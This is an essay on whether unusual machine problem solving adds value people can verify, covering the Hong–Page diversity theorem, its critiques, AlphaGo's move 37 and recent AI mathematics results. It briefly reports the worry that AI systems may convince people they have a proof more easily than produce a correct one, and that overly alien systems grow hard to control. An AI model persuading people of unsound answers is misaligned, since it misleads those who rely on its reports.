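# Whether alien machine cognition adds problem-solving value that people can still verify

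## What makes a machine's problem solving alien, and what counts as checking it?

Alien cognition is problem solving by routes that people do not use, cannot follow, or both. People call AI systems alien mainly because some of them succeed in odd ways. DW's *No human could do that* (2022) reports that after a program called Pluribus beat five leading poker professionals in 2019, one of them said it played like an alien, bluffing with bets far larger than people place. People who think alike tend to get stuck in the same places, so a solver that works differently may get further. Economists, philosophers and psychologists study this benefit as cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how solvers represent a problem or search for an answer, rather than differences of race, gender or age. A machine could add more cognitive diversity than any human colleague has, but it could also make suggestions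 that nobody is able to judge.

### Problem solving as search

Formal models usually treat problem solving as a search through a space of possible answers, an approach that Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, trace to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 work. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, illustrates most of the vocabulary with a kitchen example. A cook named Ana has made butternut squash soup and finds it bland. She has a large spice rack in front of her. The possible answers are all the soups she could make from this one.

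The value function, V, assigns each of these soups its true quality. The answers and their values form a landscape in which height represents quality. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give an industrial example in which the answers are possible designs for a petrol engine and V is the efficiency of each design.

Ana cannot see the landscape from above. She has a perspective, which is a way of representing the possible answers to herself. Formally, a perspective maps the set of answers into the solver's internal language, but Page's informal description is more useful. He says a perspective determines which answers are next to each other. When Ana reaches for the cumin, she notices the curry powder beside it and tries that instead. If the jars had been arranged by colour, she might have ended up with cinnamon.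 She also has a heuristic, a rule for which answers to try next given her current one. Her rule is to try the neighbouring jar, but another cook with the same rack might prefer to double whatever went in last.

The search then runs by hill climbing. Ana tries a candidate, keeps it if the soup is better and discards it if not, and continues until she can find no improvement with her heuristic. She has then reached a local optimum, though a better answer may exist. Whether an answer is a local optimum depends on the solver as well as the problem. Suppose that Ana is stuck at curry because the jars on either side of it make the soup worse. Ben, who keeps his spices by colour, finds mustard next to the curry, adds it, and the soup improves. Ana can now start again from Ben's soup. Hong and Page, whose model of diverse groups rests on these definitions, point out that a group can get stuck only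 at an answer where every member is stuck. Ben is therefore useful if he can improve some of the soups that Ana cannot, even if he is not the better cook.

A different suggestion is not necessarily a good one, however. Someone who thinks about the colour of car parts will have unusual ideas about fuel economy, but they will probably be useless. Page concludes that organisations need a way to identify the useful perspectives. In the kitchen, the method is tasting. In the formal models, Reijula and Kuorikoski explain, the solver adopts a new candidate if its value, V, is strictly higher than the current one's and otherwise discards it. The solver can determine every candidate's true value without error or effort.

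That is a generous assumption, and the value of Ben's suggestions depends on it. Suppose three in ten of them improve the soup by ten points on some scale of quality, and the other seven worsen it by ten. If Ana can taste, she keeps the good ones and gains three points per suggestion on average. If she has a heavy cold, she can accept everything and lose four points per suggestion, or refuse everything and gain nothing. Ben is just as different from her in both cases. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a paper on how firms learn from one another, makes the related point that diversity among searchers can substitute for ability, whereas diversity among the options complements the ability to evaluate them. It explains that a judge gains nothing by examining more candidates of equal worth, and gains more as their worth varies more. A solver with strange ideas presumably increases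 that variation, which makes good judgement more valuable and its absence more harmful.

When Ana has a cold, she can check Ben's choice of mustard only by asking him why he made it and judging his reasons. If he can't give reasons she can follow, she has no way to check it.

### Difference and opacity

People mean several things when they call a machine alien. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them as goals that diverge from human ones and an unfamiliar mix of capabilities. Neither has much to do with whether a given answer is good. A third meaning covers ideas that people were unlikely to have but can understand once someone states them. Pierucci and colleagues focus on a stronger possibility, that a language model might use distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers could then find such a distinction inside the model,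 alter it and see the output change, but still be unable to say what it represented. We don't yet know whether trained models contain such distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues argue that they could, and propose how to look for them.

The two properties that matter for problem solving are difference and opacity. A solver is different if its perspective or heuristic is unlike people's, so that it searches in ways they do not. It is opaque if people cannot follow its reasoning. Each property sometimes occurs without the other, although discussions of alien AI often treat them as if they always occurred together.

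Much machine help follows a direction set by people and produces ideas that people can understand. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay on AI and mathematics, describes how Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used machine assistance to extend a line of work on the equations of fluid flow that two other mathematicians had developed with pencil and paper. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Terence Tao over the telephone in half an hour.

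The clearest case of machine reasoning that differs from ours but can still be followed is an AI result of May 2026 on the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement, a square grid, gives only slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could raise the exponent of n above 1 by any fixed amount. An internal OpenAI model found one that does. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened proof in which the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

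The mathematicians' explanations of why people had missed the counterexample fit the search vocabulary well. If the points of Erdős's grid are treated as a number system, the grid's neighbours are point sets drawn from other number systems. Will Sawin explains that the natural next step, fixing another system and taking ever more points from it, yields the same bound that Erdős had. Nothing suggests that the choice of system matters, so a sensible person stops there, at what is in effect a local optimum. The model instead kept the size of the points bounded and let the number systems grow more complicated without limit. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of this move when he once looked briefly for a counterexample, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out on the way to an answer, and noticed that most of it went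 into refuting the conjecture, though nearly everyone believed the conjecture was true. Shankar nonetheless calls the result a very "human" proof.

The ingredients for the counterexample were largely in the literature, and the machine's approach was alien mainly in its heuristic, which was to persist on branches that people write off. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right experts would have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had had a reason to assemble them. Nobody had assembled them, so the machine still helped. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes an attempt to produce such cases deliberately. One model scores whether a combination of research ideas is coherent, another scores how likely existing research communities are to come up with it, and the procedure picks combinations that score high on coherence and low on likelihood.

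*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) argues that mathematicians often break an impasse by inventing a new formalism, in effect a new perspective, and that they need it because of the limits of the human mind. A machine without those limits has less need for such formalisms, which may be a more basic reason that it solves problems differently from people.

A machine's problem solving can be hard to follow without being alien, and this was true before modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map. They used a recognisable strategy of their own, but a computer had to check nearly two thousand configurations, and Haken thought that a full printout might run to 30,000 pages. The steps in that printout would have been plain, but there would have been far too many of them. A neural network can stay just as close to human habits and be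 opaque in a different way, because even a single step may mean nothing to a reader. According to Google DeepMind, its Go-playing program AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of expert games. A network trained only in that way would tend to choose the moves a strong player chooses, but through arithmetic that no player could follow as a line of thought. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) also holds that modern AI brings a form of opacity unlike that of the four-colour proof.

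The poker program Pluribus learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, and it developed a style that professionals found foreign and could not reconstruct. Irina Higgins, a DeepMind researcher, told DW that such systems' alien ways of analysing data can turn up things people have not thought of, but that a system that is too alien becomes hard to understand and control.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a strange and opaque move comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. The program combined search with two neural networks. In the terms used above, the policy network, which selects moves, supplies a heuristic, and the value network, which predicts the winner, estimates V. The true value of a position is the result that best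 play by both sides would produce, and nobody can work that out during a game because Go has some 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions.

At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which traditional teaching strongly discourages at that stage. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, a short reference entry, AlphaGo's policy network estimated the probability that a human player would choose the move at about one in ten thousand. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in an anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond*, that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

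The rest of the match gives experts a reason not to defer to a strong machine when it does something odd. In the fourth game, some of AlphaGo's moves again looked like errors, and at least one was. Inverse reports that Hassabis traced the program's defeat to move 79, a miscalculation that AlphaGo did not detect when it made the move. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made another move that looked like a mistake but, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo won that game, but the win does not show that the move was good, because a player can win despite a bad move. Spectators could not tell good moves from bad ones by how strange they looked. The final result did provide a check, but it came late and tested some hundreds of moves together.

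### Four things that pass for checking

*Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), a research agenda for machine-made mathematics, treats trusting a proof, understanding it and verifying it as separate problems. Verifying can mean checking an answer or checking the reasoning that led to it.

Checking an answer means testing it against the problem, regardless of where it came from. In 2026 an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be undone by another polynomial map. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) notes that finding the counterexample among a great many possibilities was the hard part, and that checking it was quick. A mathematician needs only the map and some algebra to check it, so the opacity of the machine's search doesn't make the check less reliable.

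Other answers cannot be checked by trying them out. If a machine reports that a statement holds in every case, any support for the claim lies in the argument, so a person or a computer must go through the steps. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution ceases to be smooth. Some ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours. The text is 166 pages long, and a 616,000-line version in Lean, a proof assistant, allowed a computer to check every step. Gamburd, writing soon afterwards, knew of nobody who had publicly reported reading the whole proof. So checking reasoning does not always require a person to follow it, at least where a formal language can express it. Gamburd distinguishes this proof, which people could presumably read, from proofs too tangled for anyone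 to understand in a lifetime, which he expects before long.

Understanding why an answer is right takes more than checking that it is. Gamburd quotes Henri Poincaré as saying that to understand a theory, one must know the reasons for taking the route to it, not merely that no obstacle blocks the way. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis worries that people cannot always parse the proofs that Lean verifies, and so may lose the insight that a new proof normally brings. It is also possible to grasp an argument's main ideas without having checked it. Tao had the main ideas of Buckmaster's argument after half an hour on the telephone, but that did not amount to checking it.

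Trusting the source means accepting an answer because of who or what produced it, without examining the answer or the reasoning. People accept most of what they know this way, often sensibly, but a source's record can mislead. A spectator who had watched AlphaGo win the first three games would have trusted its mistaken move 79 in the fourth. Wood makes a similar point about mathematics in Alon and colleagues: a celebrated success does not show the many times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. If she is right, a persuasive explanation from the machine is weak evidence that its answer is correct, and the feeling of having followed the explanation may be no better.

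These distinctions don't matter in a model where every solver sees V. Hong and Page acknowledge in their closing remarks that their model leaves out communication, and that solvers with different perspectives may have trouble understanding one another's solutions. When people must find out for themselves how good an answer is, the value of an alien solver depends on whether its difference leads to better answers where people are stuck, and whether people can confirm the improvement with a manageable amount of effort and without relying on the solver's own claims.

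## What did Hong and Page show about diverse groups of problem solvers?

In 2004 Hong and Page asked whether a group of weaker solvers who think differently can beat a group of strong ones. Researchers already accepted that a diverse group outperforms a uniform one if the members are equally able, and that a diverse group tends to beat its best member if the others are nearly as good. Neither finding covers the case where an employer has to choose between ability and diversity. Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for their ability to solve a hard problem, all of whom score between 60 and 90 per cent. It could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random. Under some conditions the random 20 do better, although most managers would presumably hire the top scorers. Hong and Page demonstrated the random group's advantage in a simulation and then proved a theorem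 to explain it.

### The simulation

The problem is a circle of 2,000 points. Each point stands for a possible answer, and the computer gives it a random value between 0 and 100, independent of its neighbours' values. The agents try to reach a point with as high a value as possible. They all represent the circle in the same way, so they share a perspective and differ only in their heuristics.

An agent's heuristic is an ordered list of three different clockwise jumps, each between 1 and 12 points long. Hong and Page illustrate the procedure on a smaller circle of 200 points, with an agent whose jumps are 1, 4 and 11. It starts at point 194 and looks at point 195. If the value there is lower, it stays at 194 and looks 4 points ahead, at 198. If that value is higher, it moves to 198 and looks 11 points ahead, past point 200, at point 9. If the value there is higher again, it moves to point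 9 and restarts its list. It stops when it reaches a local optimum, a point from which none of its three jumps leads to a higher value.

Twelve jump lengths give 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible heuristics, and each defines one agent. An agent's ability is its average final value over all 2,000 starting points. Hong and Page ranked the agents by ability and compared the ten best with ten drawn at random from the full set. The agents in each group took turns searching. Each started where the previous one got stuck, and after the tenth agent, the first went again. The search ended when no agent in the group could move.

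In one representative run, the best agent averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so even the weakest agents were not far behind. The ten best averaged 87.1 when working alone, and the random ten averaged 85.6. As relay teams, however, the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten reached 94.7. Teamwork added about six points for the strong agents and nine for the random ones, which more than made up for the random agents' initial deficit of a point and a half. The averages over 50 trials follow the same pattern:

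| Group size and longest jump | Best agents | Random agents | Diversity of best agents | Diversity of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 agents, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 agents, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Hong and Page measure how different two agents are by comparing their lists place by place and taking the share of places where the jumps differ. A group's diversity is the average over all its pairs. This measure is crude because it depends on the order of the jumps. An agent with the list 5, 6, 9 and another with the list 9, 5, 6 count as completely different. But where an agent gets stuck depends only on which jumps it has, so these two get stuck at the same points and neither can help the other.

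Doubling the group to 20 narrows the random agents' lead from about two points to about one. Together, ten random agents typically have about eleven of the twelve possible jumps, so another ten add little. The group of best agents gains more because its extra members come from further down the ranking and make it more varied. Allowing jumps of up to 20 positions raises the number of possible agents to 6,840 and widens the lead to about two and a half points. Hong and Page found similar results on circles of 200 to 10,000 positions, with lists of two to seven jumps, and whether the agents searched in turn or at the same time. They also report similar results from a separate experiment in which the agents shared a heuristic but had different perspectives.

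### Why the best agents resemble one another

On any given circle, some combinations of jumps lead to high values slightly more often than others, and the agents with those combinations rank highest. If an agent with the jumps 3, 7 and 11 does well, an agent that shares two of those jumps will probably do well too. The ten best agents therefore tend to be similar, even though they aren't selected for similarity, and they get stuck in many of the same places.

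Hong and Page conclude that as the pool of applicants grows, the very best problem solvers must become similar, and it gets harder to assemble a group whose members are both excellent and diverse. If an employer hires the best ten of twelve applicants, the ten will be nearly as varied as the twelve. With 1,320 applicants, enough of them will use variations on a successful approach to fill most of the ten places.

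In this argument, "best" means most successful on one particular circle. Holman, Berger and colleagues point out in *Diversity and Democracy* that the circle's random values represent a problem that none of the agents understands at all. The best agents therefore differ from experts whose skill carries over from one problem to the next.

### The theorem

In the theorem, Hong and Page leave out the details of how a solver searches and consider only where it stops. X is the set of possible answers, which they take to be finite, and V gives each answer a value between 0 and 1. A single answer, x∗, has the value 1. A solver is a function φ, where φ(x) is the answer at which the solver stops if it starts from x, and Φ is the set of available solvers. If ν(x) is the chance of starting from x, and every x has some chance, a solver's ability is its expected final value:

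E(V; φ, ν) = Σ V(φ(x)) ν(x), summed over all x in X.

The theorem needs the following assumptions.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | All solvers judge answers by the same value function | V_φ = V for every φ in Φ |
| No losses | A solver never ends at a worse answer than the one it started from | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x |
| Settling | A solver that has stopped gains nothing by trying again | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x |
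| Difficulty | No solver finds the best answer from every starting point | For every φ in Φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x∗ |
| Diversity | At every answer except the best one, some solver can move on | For every x ≠ x∗ there is a φ in Φ with φ(x) ≠ x |
| Uniqueness | One solver has greater ability than any other | E(V; φ, ν) has a single maximiser in Φ |
| No ties | No two answers have the same value | If x ≠ y, then V(x) ≠ V(y) |

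Hong and Page build the shared value function into their set-up without listing it as an assumption, and they do not mention ties. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, spells out both assumptions and credits the mathematician Abigail Thompson with noticing that the theorem fails if answers can tie. The theorem also assumes that a group can get stuck only at an answer where every member is stuck, and the relay satisfies this assumption.

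Hong and Page compare two groups of n solvers. They draw the random group from Φ, giving every solver some chance of selection on each draw and allowing repeats. For the high-ability group, they draw a larger pool of N solvers in the same way and keep the n with the greatest ability. They prove that, with probability one, there are sizes n and N for which the random group has the higher expected value.

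The proof first shows that a large enough random group will almost certainly find x∗. By the diversity assumption, at least one solver can improve on any other answer, and that solver has at least some minimum chance, m, of being picked on each draw. The chance that n draws all miss that solver is therefore at most (1 − m)ⁿ. There are |X| − 1 answers short of x∗ where the group might get stuck, so the chance that it gets stuck at any of them is at most (|X| − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With four possible answers and three equally likely solvers, this upper bound is about 5 per cent for a group of ten and below a tenth of a per cent for a group of twenty.

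The rest of the proof shows that the high-ability group does worse than the random group. The single best solver, φ∗, makes up a roughly constant share of the pool, so if the pool grows while n stays fixed, it eventually holds at least n copies of φ∗, and these fill the high-ability group. Every copy gets stuck in the same places, so the group does exactly as well as φ∗ would alone. The difficulty assumption implies that this performance is below 1, whereas the random group's can be as close to 1 as necessary.

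The best solvers are identical only in the simplified, finite version of the theorem. Hong and Page note that in their general version they become similar but need not be identical. Critics have since disputed whether the theorem establishes much beyond its own assumptions, but the proof does show what the random group needs to outperform the best solvers. The group must be large enough for its members to make up for one another's weaknesses, and the pool must be so much larger than the group that the best solvers all share the same weaknesses.

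*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) proves that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. If one answer is right and the other is wrong, the diversity assumption requires a solver that moves from the wrong answer to the right one. That solver then succeeds from every starting point, which the difficulty assumption forbids. The theorem therefore cannot be used to show that a diverse group would be better at deciding whether to accept or reject a machine's answer, even if it applied to the search that produced the answer.

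### Four answers and three solvers

Romaniega gives an example small enough to work through by hand. There are four possible answers, a, b, c and d, with values of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and a search is equally likely to start from any of them. The table gives the answer at which each solver stops.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
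| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average final value | | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

Solver 1 is the best of the three. Solvers 2 and 3 are equally good on their own, so their scores would give a manager choosing a partner for solver 1 no reason to prefer either.

Suppose the search starts from a. Solver 1 moves to b and gets stuck. Solver 2 moves from b to c and gets stuck there, and solver 1 then moves from c to d. The pair also reaches d from every other starting point, so its average is 1. If solver 3 is the partner instead, the search from a ends at b, because solver 3 is also stuck there, and the average remains 0.75. Solver 3 differs from solver 1 only at c, where solver 3 gets stuck and solver 1 does not. This difference doesn't help the pair, because solver 1 gets stuck only at b.

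Hong and Page conclude that a person's expected contribution depends on who else is working on the problem. Two people with the same test scores may contribute very different amounts to the same team. Even two weak solvers can do well together, as solvers 2 and 3 do when they average 0.8125 as a pair, more than solver 1 manages alone. Romaniega's remark that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it is true only if success means reaching d, which solvers 2 and 3 never do unless they start there.

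If solvers 1 and 2 worked separately from the same starting point and kept the better of their two results, they would average 0.8125. They average 1 in the relay only because each can start from where the other stopped. Page makes this distinction in his later account of the benefits of diversity, which he attributes to the way tools combine (he calls it superadditivity) and not to portfolio effects, the advantage of spreading one's bets. A person who asks a machine for a second opinion and picks the better answer gets only the smaller, portfolio benefit.

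Page thinks the relay can also happen outside a formal team. In the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, he compares it to a hierarchy in which people pass their solutions on, and to a market, where a finished product combines the work of many people whom nobody coordinated. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, calls the mechanism baton-passing and thinks it is worth keeping even though the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases. According to the University of Michigan's *A new seat at the table* (2026), Page and Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution argue that AI has gone from a tool people turned to after a meeting to a participant in collective thinking.

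However, solvers in the model never learn from each other. No matter how often solver 1 watches solver 2 move from b to c, it will still get stuck at b the next time. Hong and Page acknowledge this omission and suggest that learning would mean acquiring new perspectives and heuristics. A person who understood why a machine's suggestion worked might learn the heuristic behind it and need the machine less in the future.

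### Free and faultless checking

When solver 2 proposes c, the group has to recognise that c is better than b. In the model it always does, because all the solvers share V and use it to compare answers without effort or error. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises the theorem's reliance on an "oracle assumption" and argues that applying the theorem to politics underestimates how complex political problems are.

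Sharing V means that the solvers agree on what makes an answer better and can tell which answers actually are better. The agreement may be easier to do without. Barrett argues that baton-passing can also work in bargaining, where the parties have different values. But each party would presumably still need to know whether a proposed deal left it better off.

The theorem's notation makes it easy to overlook the work of checking ideas. In Romaniega's example, solver 2 stays at a when it starts there. It could have no ideas about how to improve on a, or it could have a thousand bad ideas and reject every one. φ doesn't distinguish these cases because it records only where a solver stops. Likewise, a machine that produced a thousand bad suggestions for every good one would count as just as valuable as a machine that produced only the good one. The model does not count the work somebody would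 have to do to sort through the thousand.

Before a group of ten simulated agents can establish that it is stuck, each agent has to try its three jumps from the same point, which makes thirty comparisons without an improvement. This takes a computer almost no time. If each comparison required a clinical trial or a month of a referee's time, a smaller group that stopped earlier might be the better choice, even if its answer were slightly worse.

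Small errors in judging the answers don't matter if they leave the order of the answers unchanged. The values in Romaniega's example are 1/4 apart, so the solvers could misjudge each one by a tenth and still reach d. Errors probably matter more in the simulation, because the random group's lead is only a point or two. Errors of that size would affect both groups, but the random group tries a wider variety of jumps and so has more chances to mistake a worse point for a better one.

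Larger errors can cancel the benefit of a different solver or turn it into a loss, as Ana's cold did in the kitchen. Suppose solver 2 also proposes going back to a whenever the group reaches d. A group that checks faultlessly will always refuse, so its results won't change. But if the group accepts this proposal with probability p and then stops, its average becomes 1 − 0.75p. If p is more than a third, solver 1 would do better alone, even though solver 2 still has the ability that solver 1 lacks.

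Hong and Page suggest that a firm might hire people with similar perspectives but different heuristics, because people who represent a problem similarly should find it easier to communicate their solutions. Roughly speaking, the AI system that disproved the unit distance conjecture shared mathematicians' perspective but used different heuristics, and they were able to check its proof. A machine with a truly alien perspective might help where no human heuristic would, but people would find it harder to tell whether it had helped.

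## Does the theorem prove anything, and is it diversity that does the work?

In his 2007 book *The Difference*, Page wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability is true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true. NASA and the US Geological Survey had cited his work on diversity by October 2014, when Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was false as stated, trivial once corrected, and irrelevant to the simulation it was meant to explain. Thompson is right about most of the mathematics. Her explanation of the simulation is probably wrong, though, and the reason matters for understanding what a different solver contributes.

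### Ties

The diversity assumption requires that at every answer except the best one, some solver moves to a different answer. Hong and Page took this to mean that some solver can find an improvement, but a solver can also move between two answers of equal value. Thompson's counterexample relies on such moves. The table shows where each of her three solvers stops, using Romaniega's rescaled values.

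| Starting answer | Value | Solver P | Solver Q | Solver R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | d | c | b |
| b | 2/3 | b | c | b |
| c | 2/3 | c | c | b |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average final value | | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At b, only Q moves, and it goes to c. At c, only R moves, and it goes back to b. The group can pass between b and c forever without finding d, so no group does better than P alone. The theorem becomes true if no two answers can have the same value.

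Page replied in a 2015 letter that the counterexample broke a condition in his book, which requires that from every answer short of the best, at least one solver can find a better one. Romaniega objects that the printed condition instead requires every answer short of the best to fail to be a local optimum for at least one solver. Who is right depends on the meaning of "local optimum", which Hong and Page use in two ways. They first define it as an answer the solver cannot improve. By that definition, b is a local optimum for all three solvers, so Page's condition excludes the example. In the theorem, however, they use the term for an answer at which a solver stops. Q does not stop at b, so the example satisfies the condition and the theorem fails.

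The economist Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule would be enough, just as a shopper who is indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still buys something. Romaniega answers that choosing between b and c does not lead anyone to d. Kuehn's rule would work if it ranked b and c before the search began, because either Q's move or R's would then be a loss, which the theorem does not allow. But that amounts to assuming there are no ties. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, call the correction minor, which seems fair as far as the mathematics goes.

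Ties may cause more trouble in practice. Romaniega points out that people are often unsure of an answer's value and will treat two answers as equal if their estimates are close. A group of poor judges would therefore face many more ties than V contains, and could go back and forth between mediocre answers without noticing.

### Everyone against copies of the best solver

Thompson argues that once ties are set aside, little remains to prove. The assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers together find the best answer, and that the best solver sometimes does not, no matter how many copies of it work together. So the complete set of solvers beats a team of copies of the best solver.

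Romaniega proves this version in a few lines, without using probability, and shows that the theorem doesn't need the complete set. Wherever the best solver gets stuck before reaching x∗, the diversity assumption guarantees that another solver can improve on that point. The best solver and that one partner together do better than the best solver alone.

Hong and Page's proof uses probability to get these two groups from random draws. Thompson illustrates this with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers, of which number 1 is the best. If you throw the die 50 times, the resulting group almost certainly includes all six solvers, since the chance that one is missing is less than one in a thousand. If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 solvers, all 50 will be copies of number 1, which will have come up about 1,667 times. The first group outperforms the second because it contains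 every solver, including the best.

Thompson objects that nobody can hire 50 people from six applicants. There is only one of each real applicant, so the 20 top scorers among 1,000 are 20 different people. The theorem does not show how those 20 would compare with 20 people chosen at random, although Hong and Page introduced their paper with that question. In their general version, the best solvers need only be similar rather than identical, but according to Romaniega, that version reaches its result by assuming that the top solvers cluster around the best one.

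The theorem also needs the best solver to be unique, and Romaniega shows that its conclusion can fail otherwise. Suppose that answers a, b, c and d have values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver can only get from c to d, and another can only get from a or b to c. Each averages 0.625 alone, but together they always reach d. If they tie for first place, the best performers in a large pool will include copies of both, and no random group can beat them. But if one is slightly better, its copies fill every place in the high-ability group once the pool is large enough, and the group averages only about 0.625. Real test scores are too noisy to separate solvers this close in ability, so a group of top scorers would usually contain more than one type.

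A theorem with an easy proof can still be useful, but Romaniega argues that the Hong–Page theorem adds almost nothing to its premises. By contrast, Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if its members vote independently and each is right more often than not. The Hong–Page theorem's value therefore depends on whether its premises hold, and Page's popular account omits several of them. One of the four conditions in his book is supposed to ensure that all the solvers are smart. Taken literally, it requires only that each solver's local optima can be written in a list. Romaniega notes that a solver that always went to the worst possible answer would meet this condition, because its list would contain just that answer. Page's conditions omit the assumption that a solver never ends at a worse answer than it started from, which presupposes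 that answers are checked without error.

### Randomness or coverage

The simulation does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Thompson considers the second-highest point on the circle, which an agent can improve on only by jumping to the highest point. If jumps can be up to 20 places on a circle of 2,000, the chance that the highest point is within reach is only about 1 per cent. Otherwise every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point, which violates the diversity assumption.

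There are many more such dead ends. A group whose members have c different jumps in total gets stuck at any point that is higher than all c points it can reach from there. Since the values are random and independent, about one point in c + 1 is a dead end. A group with all 20 jumps would still get stuck at about 95 of the 2,000 points.

But nobody disputes the simulation's result. Thompson reproduced it, and when Grim and colleagues compared nine random agents with the nine best on 1,000 new circles, the random agents won 97.6 per cent of the time. Grim and colleagues regard the simulation, not the theorem, as the core of Hong and Page's paper.

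Thompson thinks the random group does better because of its randomness rather than its diversity. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm, for example in testing whether a number is prime. If diversity were responsible, she argues, the most diverse groups should do better still. But when she put together several groups of ten agents with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

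But a group gets the maximum score on that measure if no two members have the same jump in the same position, which takes only ten different jumps. One agent could have the list 1, 2, 3, the next 2, 3, 4, and so on round to 10, 1, 2. This group would score 100 per cent without ever jumping more than ten places, whereas ten random agents have about 16 of the 20 possible jumps between them on average. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a wide range of moves. Thompson does not describe how she chose her groups, so it is hard to tell how much this explains.

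Grim and colleagues looked at coverage, the share of all available jumps that a group's members have between them. They used a fixed procedure to build groups with as much coverage as possible, and these groups significantly outperformed the random ones. Because they weren't chosen at random, randomness cannot be necessary for the advantage. On this account, random groups do well because picking agents at random collects different jumps fairly well. According to Grim and colleagues, Daniel Singer argues in a 2019 paper that recent research on computational complexity also undermines Thompson's appeal to randomness, and that on some measures of diversity the diverse groups are indisputably stronger than random ones.

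Thompson's two example groups support this explanation. Her ten best agents have only 10 of the 20 jumps among them, and three of these agents have the same jumps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. Her ten random agents have 19 of the 20, which is more than usual. The groups have similar scores on Hong and Page's measure, 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. But the best agents would be stuck at about 180 points on the circle and the random agents at about 100, by the rule of one point in c + 1. The figure for the best agents is rough, because they ranked highest by having jumps that suited this particular circle.

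Thompson also objects to the word "diversity". She writes that the score counts disagreements between lists, so it could also be called hostility, and the simulation would then show that hostility trumps ability. This is a good objection to Hong and Page's score, but a weaker one to coverage, because it is clear how coverage helps. A group can escape a dead end only if one of its members has a jump that leads out of it. It is much less clear how to count the moves available to real people. Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, doubts that people's methods cover the whole space of possible methods, since shared education and professional training probably make many people approach problems alike.

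Thompson also objects that the problem has a simple perfect solution, which is to check all 2,000 points and take the highest. If checking a point takes no effort, there is no reason to prefer ten agents with three jumps each. Their limits make sense only if checking does take effort, and then a fair comparison of the two groups would include that effort.

### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

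Romaniega also proves that ability trumps diversity, using assumptions meant to be at least as plausible as Hong and Page's. The members of the ability group never make an answer worse. From some answers they can all go straight to x∗, and from each of the others exactly one of them can move to another answer. The diversity group has a much wider range of moves, and from almost any answer its members can between them reach every better one. But at one particular answer, one member takes the group to a worse one.

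In both groups, the members speak in random order. If a speaker reverses the previous speaker's move, the group is deadlocked and stops where it is. The ability group only moves upwards, so it never deadlocks and always reaches x∗. In the diversity group, someone may reverse the bad move, or the bad move may reverse someone's improvement. The group therefore sometimes stops too early, so its expected value is below 1.

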